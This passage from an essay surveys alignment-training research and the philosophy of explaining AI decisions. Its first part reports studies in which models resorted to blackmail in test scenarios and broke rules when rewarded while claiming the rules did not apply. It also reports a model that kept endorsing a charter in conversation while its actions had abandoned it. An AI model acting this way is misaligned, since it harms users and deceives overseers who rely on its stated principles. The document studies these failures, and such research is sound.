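| Good behaviour in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Claude behaved well in every example in both sets, so both gave the model the right verdicts, but the examples with more reasoning helped far more. The researchers also tried selecting examples by the score of a reward model from their normal training, which helped even less than the first set.

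Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios, with less than a twentieth of the text, even though the advice looked much less like the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can produce good results on that test and little else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

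### What else changed besides the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why a behaviour makes sense, but their results leave room for doubt. Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last step, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

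Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas achieved very little until Claude rewrote the answers. The first drafts presumably gave reasons too, since the researchers had already told Claude to write in line with its constitution. Rewriting may have improved those reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, its tone, and how carefully it dealt with the user's situation. The instruction in the second set of scenarios could also have changed more than the reasons, because it told Claude to leave final decisions to people as well as to think carefully. Deferring to people is a behaviour that makes blackmail less likely, whatever the reason for it.

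A fairer test would keep the advice fixed and change only the reasons. Researchers could train one model on the rewritten answers, another on the same answers without their justifications, and a third on answers that give the same advice with equally fluent justifications that don't support it. If only the first model behaved well, the content of the reasons would be the likely cause.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct further by putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, a technique with no obvious connection to reasons. They also reduced misconduct by training on fictional stories about kind and ethical AI systems. They suspect that showing the characters' reasons and good mental health helped, but they admit that any stories about kind AI might have worked as well.

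Anthropic makes Claude and designed these tests, and its researchers tried many versions of the training examples, so some of the success may be specific to their methods. They say other organisations may find that undocumented details matter. A team at Google DeepMind had mixed results when it adapted both studies for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved results on all its behavioural tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them, but the team spent weeks getting the documents to work at all.

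OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. The documents included each system's reasons for avoiding the alternative. After further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, the two models behaved much the same in realistic conversations and tasks, and in one test the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. However, the documents were mostly fictional accounts of other systems, and the researchers deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. Kutasov's and Li's teams both found that documents worked best when combined with examples.

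### Three things a model might have learned

If a model trained on documents and examples behaves better in new situations, it may have learned the intended reason. It may instead have learned a broader pattern that usually occurs with the reason, as green occurs with leaving the road. Or it may have learned to recite the reason while its behaviour depends on something else.

The cheese experiment suggests how to tell these apart. A model that can only recite should praise affordability when asked but show no preference for affordable art. The model in the experiment did prefer affordable art, so recital alone doesn't explain its behaviour. But cheap things also tend to be plain and familiar, so a model that had learned to like plain, familiar things would choose cream cheese, the bus and a poster, just as one that cared about affordability would.

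To separate the last two, a researcher could tell the model that a shop now sells Brie for less than cream cheese. A model that chooses by affordability should now pick the Brie, while one that chooses by familiarity should still pick the cream cheese. She could repeat the test with cheap but exotic fruit, or with an expensive brand of plain bread. She could also look for a feature in the model that represents cost, suppress it, and check whether the choices change while the preference for familiar things stays the same.

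Google DeepMind's team describes a model that learned a pattern instead of a reason. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Each of their examples was sensible, but nearly all of them contained a clarifying question, and the model began to ask for clarification even when the user wanted to know what 1 + 1 was. If it had learned to ask because a request could mean several things, it would have just answered "2".

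Kutasov and colleagues' tests of the original Claude Sonnet 4 support the same conclusion. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The reasons against blackmail don't depend on the blackmailer's name, so some of the model's good behaviour must have come from playing a character it had learned. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

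### A charter the model could still recite

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, compared what a model says with what it does more directly. Their models chose ships for trading voyages in an invented world, and could choose either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who pursued profit.

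All the models were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model first trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model first trained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result on a much larger scale.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model trained on the altered set followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it answered questions about the charter as accurately as before and endorsed it about as often, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

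Despite this, the 90% result suggests that the model had learned to do more than recite. The documents seem to have given it an assumption about what the examples had in common, which a few contrary examples could overturn. Before the change, all 8,192 examples fitted both motives, so the documents could decide between them. Afterwards, all 8,192 still fitted profit, but only 8,028 fitted the charter. A human dispatcher who had accepted the reasons for the charter might well have taken the other 164 cases for mistakes.

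Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples, so that models could learn them only from the documents. The documents raised obedience to these two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. This is weak generalisation, but the test is hard, because a model that had learned the principles behind the other five rules would still have to remember these two, unless they follow from the same principles.

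Other researchers have found that values taught through documents can fade even when later training contains no contrary examples. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction-following training. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the advantage from their documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. But much of that practice aimed to make the model harmless, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

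### When rewards pull the other way

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) examined what happens when later rewards conflict with what a model has learned. They taught copies of an open model from OpenAI the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, but varied the motive. One version gave no reason. Another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution said so. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America, arguing for instance that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. When asked about their choices, the second and third models each cited the motive they had learned.

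Then they rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All of the models learned to break them, and the motive made little difference to how much they did so. In nearly all of their harmful answers, the models argued that the rules didn't cover the case. A model that received the same rewards but had never learned the rules argued this in about a third of its harmful answers.

If a model's good behaviour depended on the reason it cites, different reasons should hold up differently. They didn't, which is evidence that the model was only reciting its reason, or at least that the reason had little influence. But national advantage is an odd reason not to hurt people, and the reward might have overwhelmed a better reason too. Li and colleagues found that more natural explanations did reduce the misuse of rules, although The Decoder notes that they hadn't tested their method against reinforcement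 learning. Researchers could combine the two experiments by teaching models the same rule with a good reason, an irrelevant reason or no reason. They could then apply the same rewards for breaking the rule and see whether the model with the good reason follows it longest.

Even a model that passed every test might not have preserved anyone's reasons. Nobody in the cheese experiment had preferred cream cheese for its price or out of patriotism. The researchers wrote both rationales, and each model learned the one it was given. A hospital could likewise use documents to teach a model that nurses worry about fast breathing. If the nurses had actually been responding to patients' restless hands, their reason would still be missing, and the model's rationale would make the omission harder to notice. Tags like those in the robot experiment at least come from the person who made the judgement, though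 she may be wrong about her reasons.

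## Does explaining how a model works justify its output?

If researchers can work out exactly what produced each of a model's verdicts, someone who receives an unwelcome verdict can learn what caused it, but she may still want to know whether it was right.

### Edith's three questions

Edith, who is 71, applies for the benefit that Bench-Capon invented for pensioners visiting a husband or wife in hospital. She has paid her contributions and has £1,200 in savings. Her husband is an out-patient at a hospital 30 miles away. The model that handles applications rejects hers.

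She first asks which of her details produced the refusal. A researcher changes them one at a time and reruns the model. Changing her savings to £200 or £2,900 makes no difference, but the model accepts her if the hospital is 60 miles away or if her husband is an in-patient. So the refusal depended on both the 30-mile distance and her husband being an out-patient.

Edith next asks whether those details ought to count against her. An official checks the rules and finds that the details do count, because an out-patient's hospital has to be at least 50 miles away. If the researcher had found that the refusal depended on the number of letters in her surname, the official would have found no rule to support it. He couldn't have learned from the network which details ought to count, because a weight on surnames looks much like a weight on distance. Even if the network contained a representation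 of the rules, someone would have to check it against the rules themselves.

Finally, Edith asks why anyone would make such a rule. If the department wants to help with fares, it makes sense to pay people who travel a long way, but not to refuse the wife of an in-patient because she travels 70 miles. Bench-Capon chose the condition because it was difficult, so it has no good defence. Even if a network applied the condition perfectly and researchers could explain exactly how, that would give Edith no reason to think the condition fair.

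Interpretability can only show what produced the refusal. The answers to the other questions come from the rules and from an argument about the benefit's purpose. Even if the model had based its refusal on Edith's surname, an official could justify refusing her by citing the 30 miles. According to *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, the law is also concerned with an institution's justifying reasons, not an official's personal motives.

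### A straight line through a curved rule

Finding out what produced an output is usually harder than in Edith's case, because a real model may have thousands of inputs that interact. LIME, one of the tools that Steging and colleagues used, runs a model on many altered versions of one case and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object that a weighted sum can match a more complex model near one case but not everywhere. LIME may therefore give different weights for two people whom the same model turns down for a loan.

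The distance rule shows how this could mislead someone. Edith would do better if the hospital were further away, so LIME should give distance a positive weight in her case. George, whose wife is an in-patient 70 miles away, would do better if the hospital were nearer, so LIME should give distance a negative weight in his. Both explanations may be accurate for their own cases, but an official who applied Edith's to George would wrongly conclude that a greater distance would help him.

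In *Axe the X in XAI*, Andrés Páez doubts that anyone can truthfully explain a deep network's outputs. The bank could give Lucie all of SmartCredit's roughly 150,000 connection weights, and these would imply her score of 550, but she couldn't tell from them how her income affected it. Páez adds that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different networks would predict equally well. This is unconvincing, since only one of those networks is running and its operator can read the weights from a file. His point about Lucie's income is better, but it leaves room for partial explanations, such as the finding that a distance of 60 miles would have reversed Edith's refusal.

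### Beliefs, goals and brain scans

John Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) that partial explanations are often enough for assessing a decision. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits, but it is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and to expect one of the best few moves.

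Zerilli argues that people already accept explanations of each other's decisions that cite only goals and beliefs. When a council bans tall buildings, it is enough to learn that the councillors wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary, without details of their brain activity. Human brains are as hard to follow in detail as neural networks, so if a network takes over an official's job, Zerilli sees no initial reason to demand more of it. The explanation should be short enough to understand and should predict what the system would do in other cases, which tests whether the factors it cites really influenced the decision.

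Zerilli's main example is a network that scores prisoners for parole. One of its beliefs, greatly simplified, might be that a prisoner over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is a high risk. Real tools can be almost this predictable. He cites research that found age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the results of an American tool that used 137 variables. If an explanation showed that a tool had based a prisoner's score on his Hispanic heritage and his brother's conviction for union picketing, the prisoner would have enough to challenge it.

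*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque, partly because human reasons can regulate conduct. An official who tells Edith that distance decided her case has some motive to treat the next out-patient's wife in the same way, if only to avoid looking dishonest. LIME's explanations, by contrast, do not change the model. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, add that people expect more from machines. They might accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but they would be less ready to take an artificial agent's word for it.

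Zerilli holds that whoever uses an explanation to assess a decision must already know the norms of the field, such as those of fair sentencing or prudent lending. On his view, an official who knows the rules in Edith's case often needs to know only what produced the refusal.

### One bad input is enough

Zerilli also discusses a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of its training photographs of wolves had snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone who learns that the network relied on it can dismiss that basis as spurious. The explanation undermines a verdict in both this example and the prisoner's, but it is much harder for an explanation to support one.

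Bench-Capon's networks awarded the pensioners' benefit to young children. A researcher who examined one of these awards might have found that it depended only on contributions, marriage and capital, all of which are relevant under the rules. The award was still wrong because age had not affected the network's decision. To support an award, she would have to show that the network's information was true and that every relevant fact had the right effect, and she would need the rules to identify the relevant facts. She could undermine the network's grounds by finding just one input that affected the award but shouldn't have.

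Undermining a verdict also requires a norm, because somebody has to know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Hardly anyone would dispute that norm, but people can argue for years about how much a prisoner's age should count.

The discovery about snow undermines the network's verdict as evidence, but the animal may still be a wolf. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater. He contrasted it with a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a DNA test showing that the animal is a husky. Finding that the model had relied on Edith's surname would undercut its refusal, but she might still be ineligible. A letter proving that her husband was an in-patient would rebut the refusal.

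Some inputs are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Zerilli mentions a system that might find an association between asthma and recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew this would not take a low risk score as a reason to send an asthmatic home. But researchers can't always find out what explains a correlation. Zerilli admits that even a rich explanation of the system may then leave a reviewer unable to assess its decision, though he thinks dismissing a finding just because it is counterintuitive would be rash.

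### Cancelling a reason or adding one against

Kevin Baum and colleagues (2022) want explanations that help a person decide whether to follow a system's advice. In their example, a manager, Herbert, puts an applicant, April, among his top three for a job, but the hiring system leaves her out. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his choice will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or not, and Baum and colleagues argue that he won't be fully responsible for it.

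An explanation that gave the system's reasons would show Herbert where his own differ. The difference may be over a fact, such as how much experience April has, or over how a fact bears on the decision. Suppose April went to Yale after her mother bribed the university. Neither the system nor Herbert gives her credit for Yale, but the system counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character, while Herbert counts it in her favour because it shows that her parents are rich and well connected.

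Herbert might instead learn only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He would not know whether the bribe cancelled the credit for Yale or counted against her separately. Suppose she needs 5 points, and has 3 for Yale and 4 for everything else. She ends up with 4 whether the bribe cancels the 3 points for Yale or leaves them in place and subtracts 3 for bad character. But an otherwise identical applicant whose degree was worth only 1 point would end up with 4 if the bribe cancelled the credit for her degree, and 2 if it subtracted 3 points.

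Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as a system's motivating reason if it played the right part in determining the recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of it. On their view, interpretability gives a person considerations to weigh against his own, but he may weigh them badly. Herbert could fully understand the system's objection to bribery and still hire April for her mother's money, though he would at least be responsible for doing so.

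### Are they the model's reasons?

Joris Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that both Zerilli and Baum's team are mistaken. He considers two families of views about what it means to explain a decision in terms of someone's reasons, and concludes that neither fits explanations of black-box models.

On the first family of views, such an explanation describes the causes of the decision or the dispositions behind it. Graff summarises his objection briefly, and one way to fill it out is this:

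1. A reason explanation cites a consideration that the decision-maker took to favour her verdict.
2. Taking a consideration to favour a verdict is a normative attitude.
3. If reason explanations are causal or dispositional, the decision-maker's causal states or dispositions must ground that attitude.
4. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do this.
5. So there is no good basis for treating explanations of such models as reason explanations.

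Baum and colleagues require less than the first two steps do, but Graff's demand reflects a real difference between officials and classifiers. If the department abolishes the distance rule, an official who hears about it will normally stop treating distance as a reason to refuse people. A classifier will keep refusing them until someone retrains it, because its output depends on distance but not on whether distance ought to matter.

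*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends speaking of a system's own reasons, and starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. A system that recommends what the facts favour in many different situations does seem to respond to those facts. However, Bench-Capon's networks did very well on ordinary tests without using distance at all, so working well overall doesn't show that a system responds to any particular reason.

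On the second family of views, a reason explanation interprets a decision by showing what seemed good about it to the person who made it. Graff's objection here could run as follows:

1. A reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective.
2. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decision-maker thought that this consideration counted.
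3. Such answers assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.
4. Black-box models and the tools designed to explain them do not meet these conditions.
5. So the tools do not provide reason explanations.

An official could tell Edith that distance matters because the department wants to save its money for people with long journeys. A SHAP chart shows only how much the distance contributed to the model's output. Zerilli would answer that the model has goals too, but he concedes that they are rather trivial. A parole tool's goal is to assign risk scores, which is very different from caring whether released prisoners will hurt anyone.

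The claim that models lack recognisable beliefs is easier to dispute. Cappelen and Dever argue that what a system's states are about depends on things outside it, such as its history, and that theories of this kind should not be based only on humans. SmartCredit's low scores could be about credit risk because it learned from scores that human assessors gave when judging credit risk. It might therefore represent Lucie as a bad risk even if its internal workings don't resemble the assessors'. It would then have something like a belief, but still no concern that made refusing her seem worthwhile.

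Graff prefers to call the results of these tools causal explanations, and warns that calling them reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on models too much. Zerilli would lose little by adopting this wording. "The verdict depended on snow" undermines the verdict just as well as "the network believed that snow indicates a wolf", and Zerilli accepts that explanations without beliefs and goals may be enough. But the wording could matter to Edith. If an official tells her that distance was the model's reason, she may think that something considered her case and found the distance important.

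### When the model answers back

Graff's arguments are about black-box models and the tools that explain them. These arguments may not extend to language models, which *Language and Thought* (2025) describes as the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across different subjects. Suppose a language model refuses Edith's claim because the hospital is only 30 miles away. She replies that the hospital admitted her husband on Monday. The model answers that 30 miles is close enough for an in-patient, and withdraws the refusal.

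In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars held that crediting someone with knowledge places her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and does not just describe what is going on in her. Robert Brandom developed this into an account of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but a child who calls something red also commits herself to its being coloured and is no longer entitled to call it green all over. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that, on this account, understanding a claim means tracking what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to make it. The paper contrasts taking part in this game with merely contributing to the circulation of language.

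Did the model take part when it withdrew Edith's refusal? Mohiz Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies Brandom's standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. On that standard, speakers who turn out to have said incompatible things must withdraw or repair something, and must then stick to the repair. One answer can't show what language models do in general, but researchers could use the standard to design an experiment.

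A researcher could reply to some of a model's refusals with a relevant fact, such as the husband's admission, to others with an irrelevant one, such as his liking for the nurses, and to the rest with only "Are you sure?" A model that responds to reasons should withdraw its refusal only after the relevant fact. If a model withdrew 90% of its refusals after a relevant fact and 80% after "Are you sure?", most of its withdrawals would have had little to do with reasons. This is a realistic worry, since that question sometimes changed models' answers in Chua and Evans's experiments.

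Commitments are also supposed to last. A language model may start each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a concession to Edith on Monday may have no effect on Tuesday. If the model refuses her again, she will complain to the department, because a decision can bind the department in a way that it can't bind the model.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current language models already respond to reasons to some extent. It uses a modest standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which doesn't require an agent to be highly intelligent or always right. The paper argues that models could not cope with demanding conversations unless they tracked their users' reasons. It then suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons can also respond to its own. This last step is doubtful, because an actor who plays Othello has to follow Othello's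 reasons for killing Desdemona but doesn't share them.

Perhaps people ask too much when they want the reasons that actually produced a model's answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would explain the answer if they were true, not a trace of the mechanism, and suggests that human explanations work the same way. A language model can often supply such reasons. They can help someone judge whether the answer is acceptable, but they don't show what produced it, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition.

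Graff's arguments are therefore weaker against language models, though they still have some force. A language model can answer further questions that a SHAP chart can't, but the experiments with planted hints show that its answers often leave out what influenced its output. As for normative attitudes, researchers can test whether a model stops treating distance as a reason once it learns that the department has abolished the rule. If it does, it has a disposition that the classifier lacks. A philosopher could still deny that this disposition is a normative attitude, but would have to explain what an official has beyond such a disposition.

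For some purposes, Edith doesn't need to settle these questions. If the model's output includes an argument that the rule about out-patients makes no sense, she can use it in an appeal. Whether the argument is good depends on the rule and the purpose of the benefit, so nobody has to look inside the model to judge it.

### Justifying the system and justifying the refusal

The department might respond to Edith's complaint by defending its decision to use a model at all. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes this from explaining a model's mechanism or one of its outputs. Yao calls such a defence a role-explanation. It justifies using a model by describing the model's place in its social setting, which might include who acts on its outputs and what happens to the people those outputs affect.

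Babic and colleagues suggest that a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They discuss a model that predicts when patients will die. Explaining a prediction to a patient would not settle whether anyone should have told him. For a model that allocates donated organs, the important question is whether the allocation is fair, and explaining the calculation does not answer that either. The philosopher Elanor Taylor similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the system may be unable to provide what people hope to get from an explanation.

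On this view interpretability is optional, but it can still reveal faults that are hard to detect from outcomes. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm can reduce trust in it. A department that checked only outcomes could miss this penalty, while someone who could read the algorithm would see it immediately. If one patient in a hundred drives such a car, the penalty redirects only about one organ in a thousand, which hardly anyone would notice in the totals.

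Good reasons for using a system also don't establish that each of its verdicts is correct. Suppose the benefits model gets 99 claims in 100 right and answers within a day, whereas officials used to take three months and made more mistakes. The department would have good grounds for using it. But if the model's decision didn't take into account that Edith's husband was now an in-patient, the refusal of her claim would be wrong even if the model got the other 99 right. An official who has only the refusal and the model's record can't tell whether the model got her claim wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether he is still justified in believing that she is ineligible.

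## When is a reliable verdict enough without reasons?

The official in Edith's case has a refusal and a record of 99 correct decisions in 100. He may need nothing more according to reliabilism, an influential view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can give reasons for it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed the best-known version. Reliabilism explains why people can be justified in trusting their recognition of a face even though, as Polanyi observed, they can't say how they recognise it. It also gives people grounds to prefer Goldberg's formulas to the clinicians the formulas imitated, since the formulas were right more often.

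### A dose that nobody can explain

*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applied Goldman's idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine. They imagine dose-AI, a program that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting its doses if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

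A program can have a good record without being reliable. Suppose two programs each got their first ten doses right, but one is right 99% of the time, while the other is right only half the time and was lucky. The first is almost twice as likely to get the next dose right. A program that is right half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right, but if a hospital tried a thousand such programs, at least one would probably do it.

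On Goldman's view, dose-AI only has to be reliable, and the staff don't have to know that it is. But a doctor who has to defend a dose to a patient needs evidence that the program is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds. Developers can compare the program's calculations with known solutions and its results with clinical data. They can test whether a result merely reflects one of the model's simplifications. They can check how well similar methods have worked. Experts can also assess the program and its results.

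In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. A hospital could in principle have discovered all of this without tracing how the software worked.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that tools for explaining models can replace such evidence. A tool meant to show how dose-AI works might leave out an important variable, so a doctor would also need grounds for trusting the tool, perhaps from another tool. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that some explanations avoid this regress. The researcher who found that a distance of 60 miles would reverse Edith's refusal needed no second tool to confirm it. Durán and Jongsma also say transparency is necessary but not sufficient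 for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

Even a justified belief about a patient doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, treat this gap between justified belief and justified action as a reason to remain wary.

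### What a good record can hide

The official's figure of 99% covers all claims, but his belief is about a refusal. Suppose that only 200 of 10,000 applicants are ineligible, and that the model is right for 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It correctly refuses 198 people and wrongly refuses 98, so about a third of its refusals are wrong.

The errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose 120 of the 10,000 applicants have a husband or wife who switched between out-patient and in-patient status after they applied. If 60 of the model's 100 errors are in this group, it is right for only half of them and for 99.6% of everyone else. Edith is in this group, so whether a reliable process produced her refusal depends on how we describe the process. "The model" is reliable, but "the model when a patient's status has changed" isn't. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description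 the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution.

A practical reply is to break the record down by group. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, count results for separate groups as evidence about reliability, because a good overall score can hide failures in some of them. This depends on somebody thinking of the right groups. The department won't check patients who changed status separately unless it suspects the change matters. Similarly, Bench-Capon had to know the distance rule to test whether his networks had learned it.

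A system's record may also be weak evidence about cases unlike those in it. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis, though this doesn't by itself show that the doctors were right. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. The definition is sensible, but a hospital still has to infer this tendency from the cases it has. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask for trials in new settings, stress tests for foreseeable changes, and rules for when not to use the system. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma welcome a critic's suggestion to add measures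 of how uncertain a system is about each output.

The hardest problem for a model trained on human judgements is that it may be reliable about the wrong thing. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random face from each group, the network would rate the "criminal" one as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán takes the score, less accurately, to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly.

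When Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original labels did have some connection with the photographs. But Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal because of his face. What counts as a crime depends on law, and who commits one depends partly on social circumstances, and the network took neither into account. Similarly, Peterson's model could predict how trustworthy people would find a face, but such impressions did not predict which students would cheat.

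Durán replies that reliability depends on both accuracy and whether a system uses its concepts in a scientifically sound way. Ferrario and colleagues similarly ask whether a prediction is about the right thing or a poor substitute for it. A reliabilist can therefore reject the face classifier without looking inside it.

This is a good reply, but it still depends on reasons. People have to know what bears on the verdict to decide whether a conviction is an adequate measure of criminality, or which groups of claimants to test separately. Under reliabilism, the official may not have to give reasons for Edith's refusal, but the people who choose the target and design the tests still need reasons.

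### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli's doubts about demanding more of networks than of officials go back to *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), where he and his colleagues argue that demands for transparency often apply a double standard. In their view, people who accept an official's decision even though his stated reasons may not be his real ones have no good basis for rejecting a machine's decision just because its workings are obscure. The shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings seem to support this argument.

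Buijsman discusses a related argument by Alex London about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Some treatments that doctors chose on plausible theoretical grounds, however, turned out to harm patients. London concludes that evidence of success is a better guide than an explanation.

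Buijsman replies that doctors can explain why they prescribe lithium even if they can't explain why it works. They can point to trials and to patients with similar symptoms who improved. But a doctor who relies on a well-tested algorithm can also point to its trials. Buijsman's stronger point is that lithium doesn't decide who has bipolar disorder, whereas a diagnostic algorithm helps doctors make that decision or makes it in their place. Other doctors can normally ask what a diagnosis is based on and assess the answer.

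Besides describing how they reached a verdict, people can respond when someone challenges it. Edith can ask the official which rule he applied and tell him that the hospital admitted her husband on Monday. He can check, change his decision, and handle similar cases the same way. If he ignores her, his manager can discipline him. None of this requires him to know what happened in his brain. The double-standard argument shows that it would be unfair to demand a perfect account of a model's workings when people can't give one of their own, but it doesn't show that Edith should accept a decision-maker who can't respond to her.

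The department could have a person respond on the model's behalf. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to stay involved in this way. In their reply to critics, they say doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, and should be responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. They also warn that doctors who use such systems may lose some of their skills.

But involving a person can make the verdicts less accurate. Ferrario and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI often did better than people alone. On average, though, they did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone, and on prediction tasks they did significantly worse. A department that cared only about accuracy might therefore stop letting officials overrule the model. Edith would then be less likely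 to receive a wrong decision, but nobody could correct it if she did.

The law doesn't always require people to give reasons either. Jurors, for example, can convict someone without explaining why. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) suggest that jurors' discussions with each other restrain their judgement, as a duty to explain it otherwise would. Jurors also hear both sides before they decide, so the defendant has a chance to answer the prosecution's case.

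### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which people trust even though scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People rely instead on clinical trials and on the institutions that approve medicines, provided they believe those institutions care about safety.

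Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with an American appeal court. The appeal judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. She reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking what really moved him, unless there is evidence of something like a bribe. In the same way, they think a patient near the bottom of a kidney queue needs to hear why his place is fair.

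One weakness of the comparison is that the trial judge wrote an opinion, so the appeal judge has reasons to review. If a model has produced only a place in a queue, someone at the hospital must supply the reasons, and may supply whatever sounds best. Babic and colleagues want people, not machines, to provide these justifications, and they recognise that people can use them to pacify patients and suppress criticism. A justification is still useful because others can test it. If a hospital says that it treats the sickest flu patients first, a critic can check whether it does. She may find that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones because its measure of sickness misses more of the Black patients who are seriously ill, in which case the stated reason would not justify the refusals.

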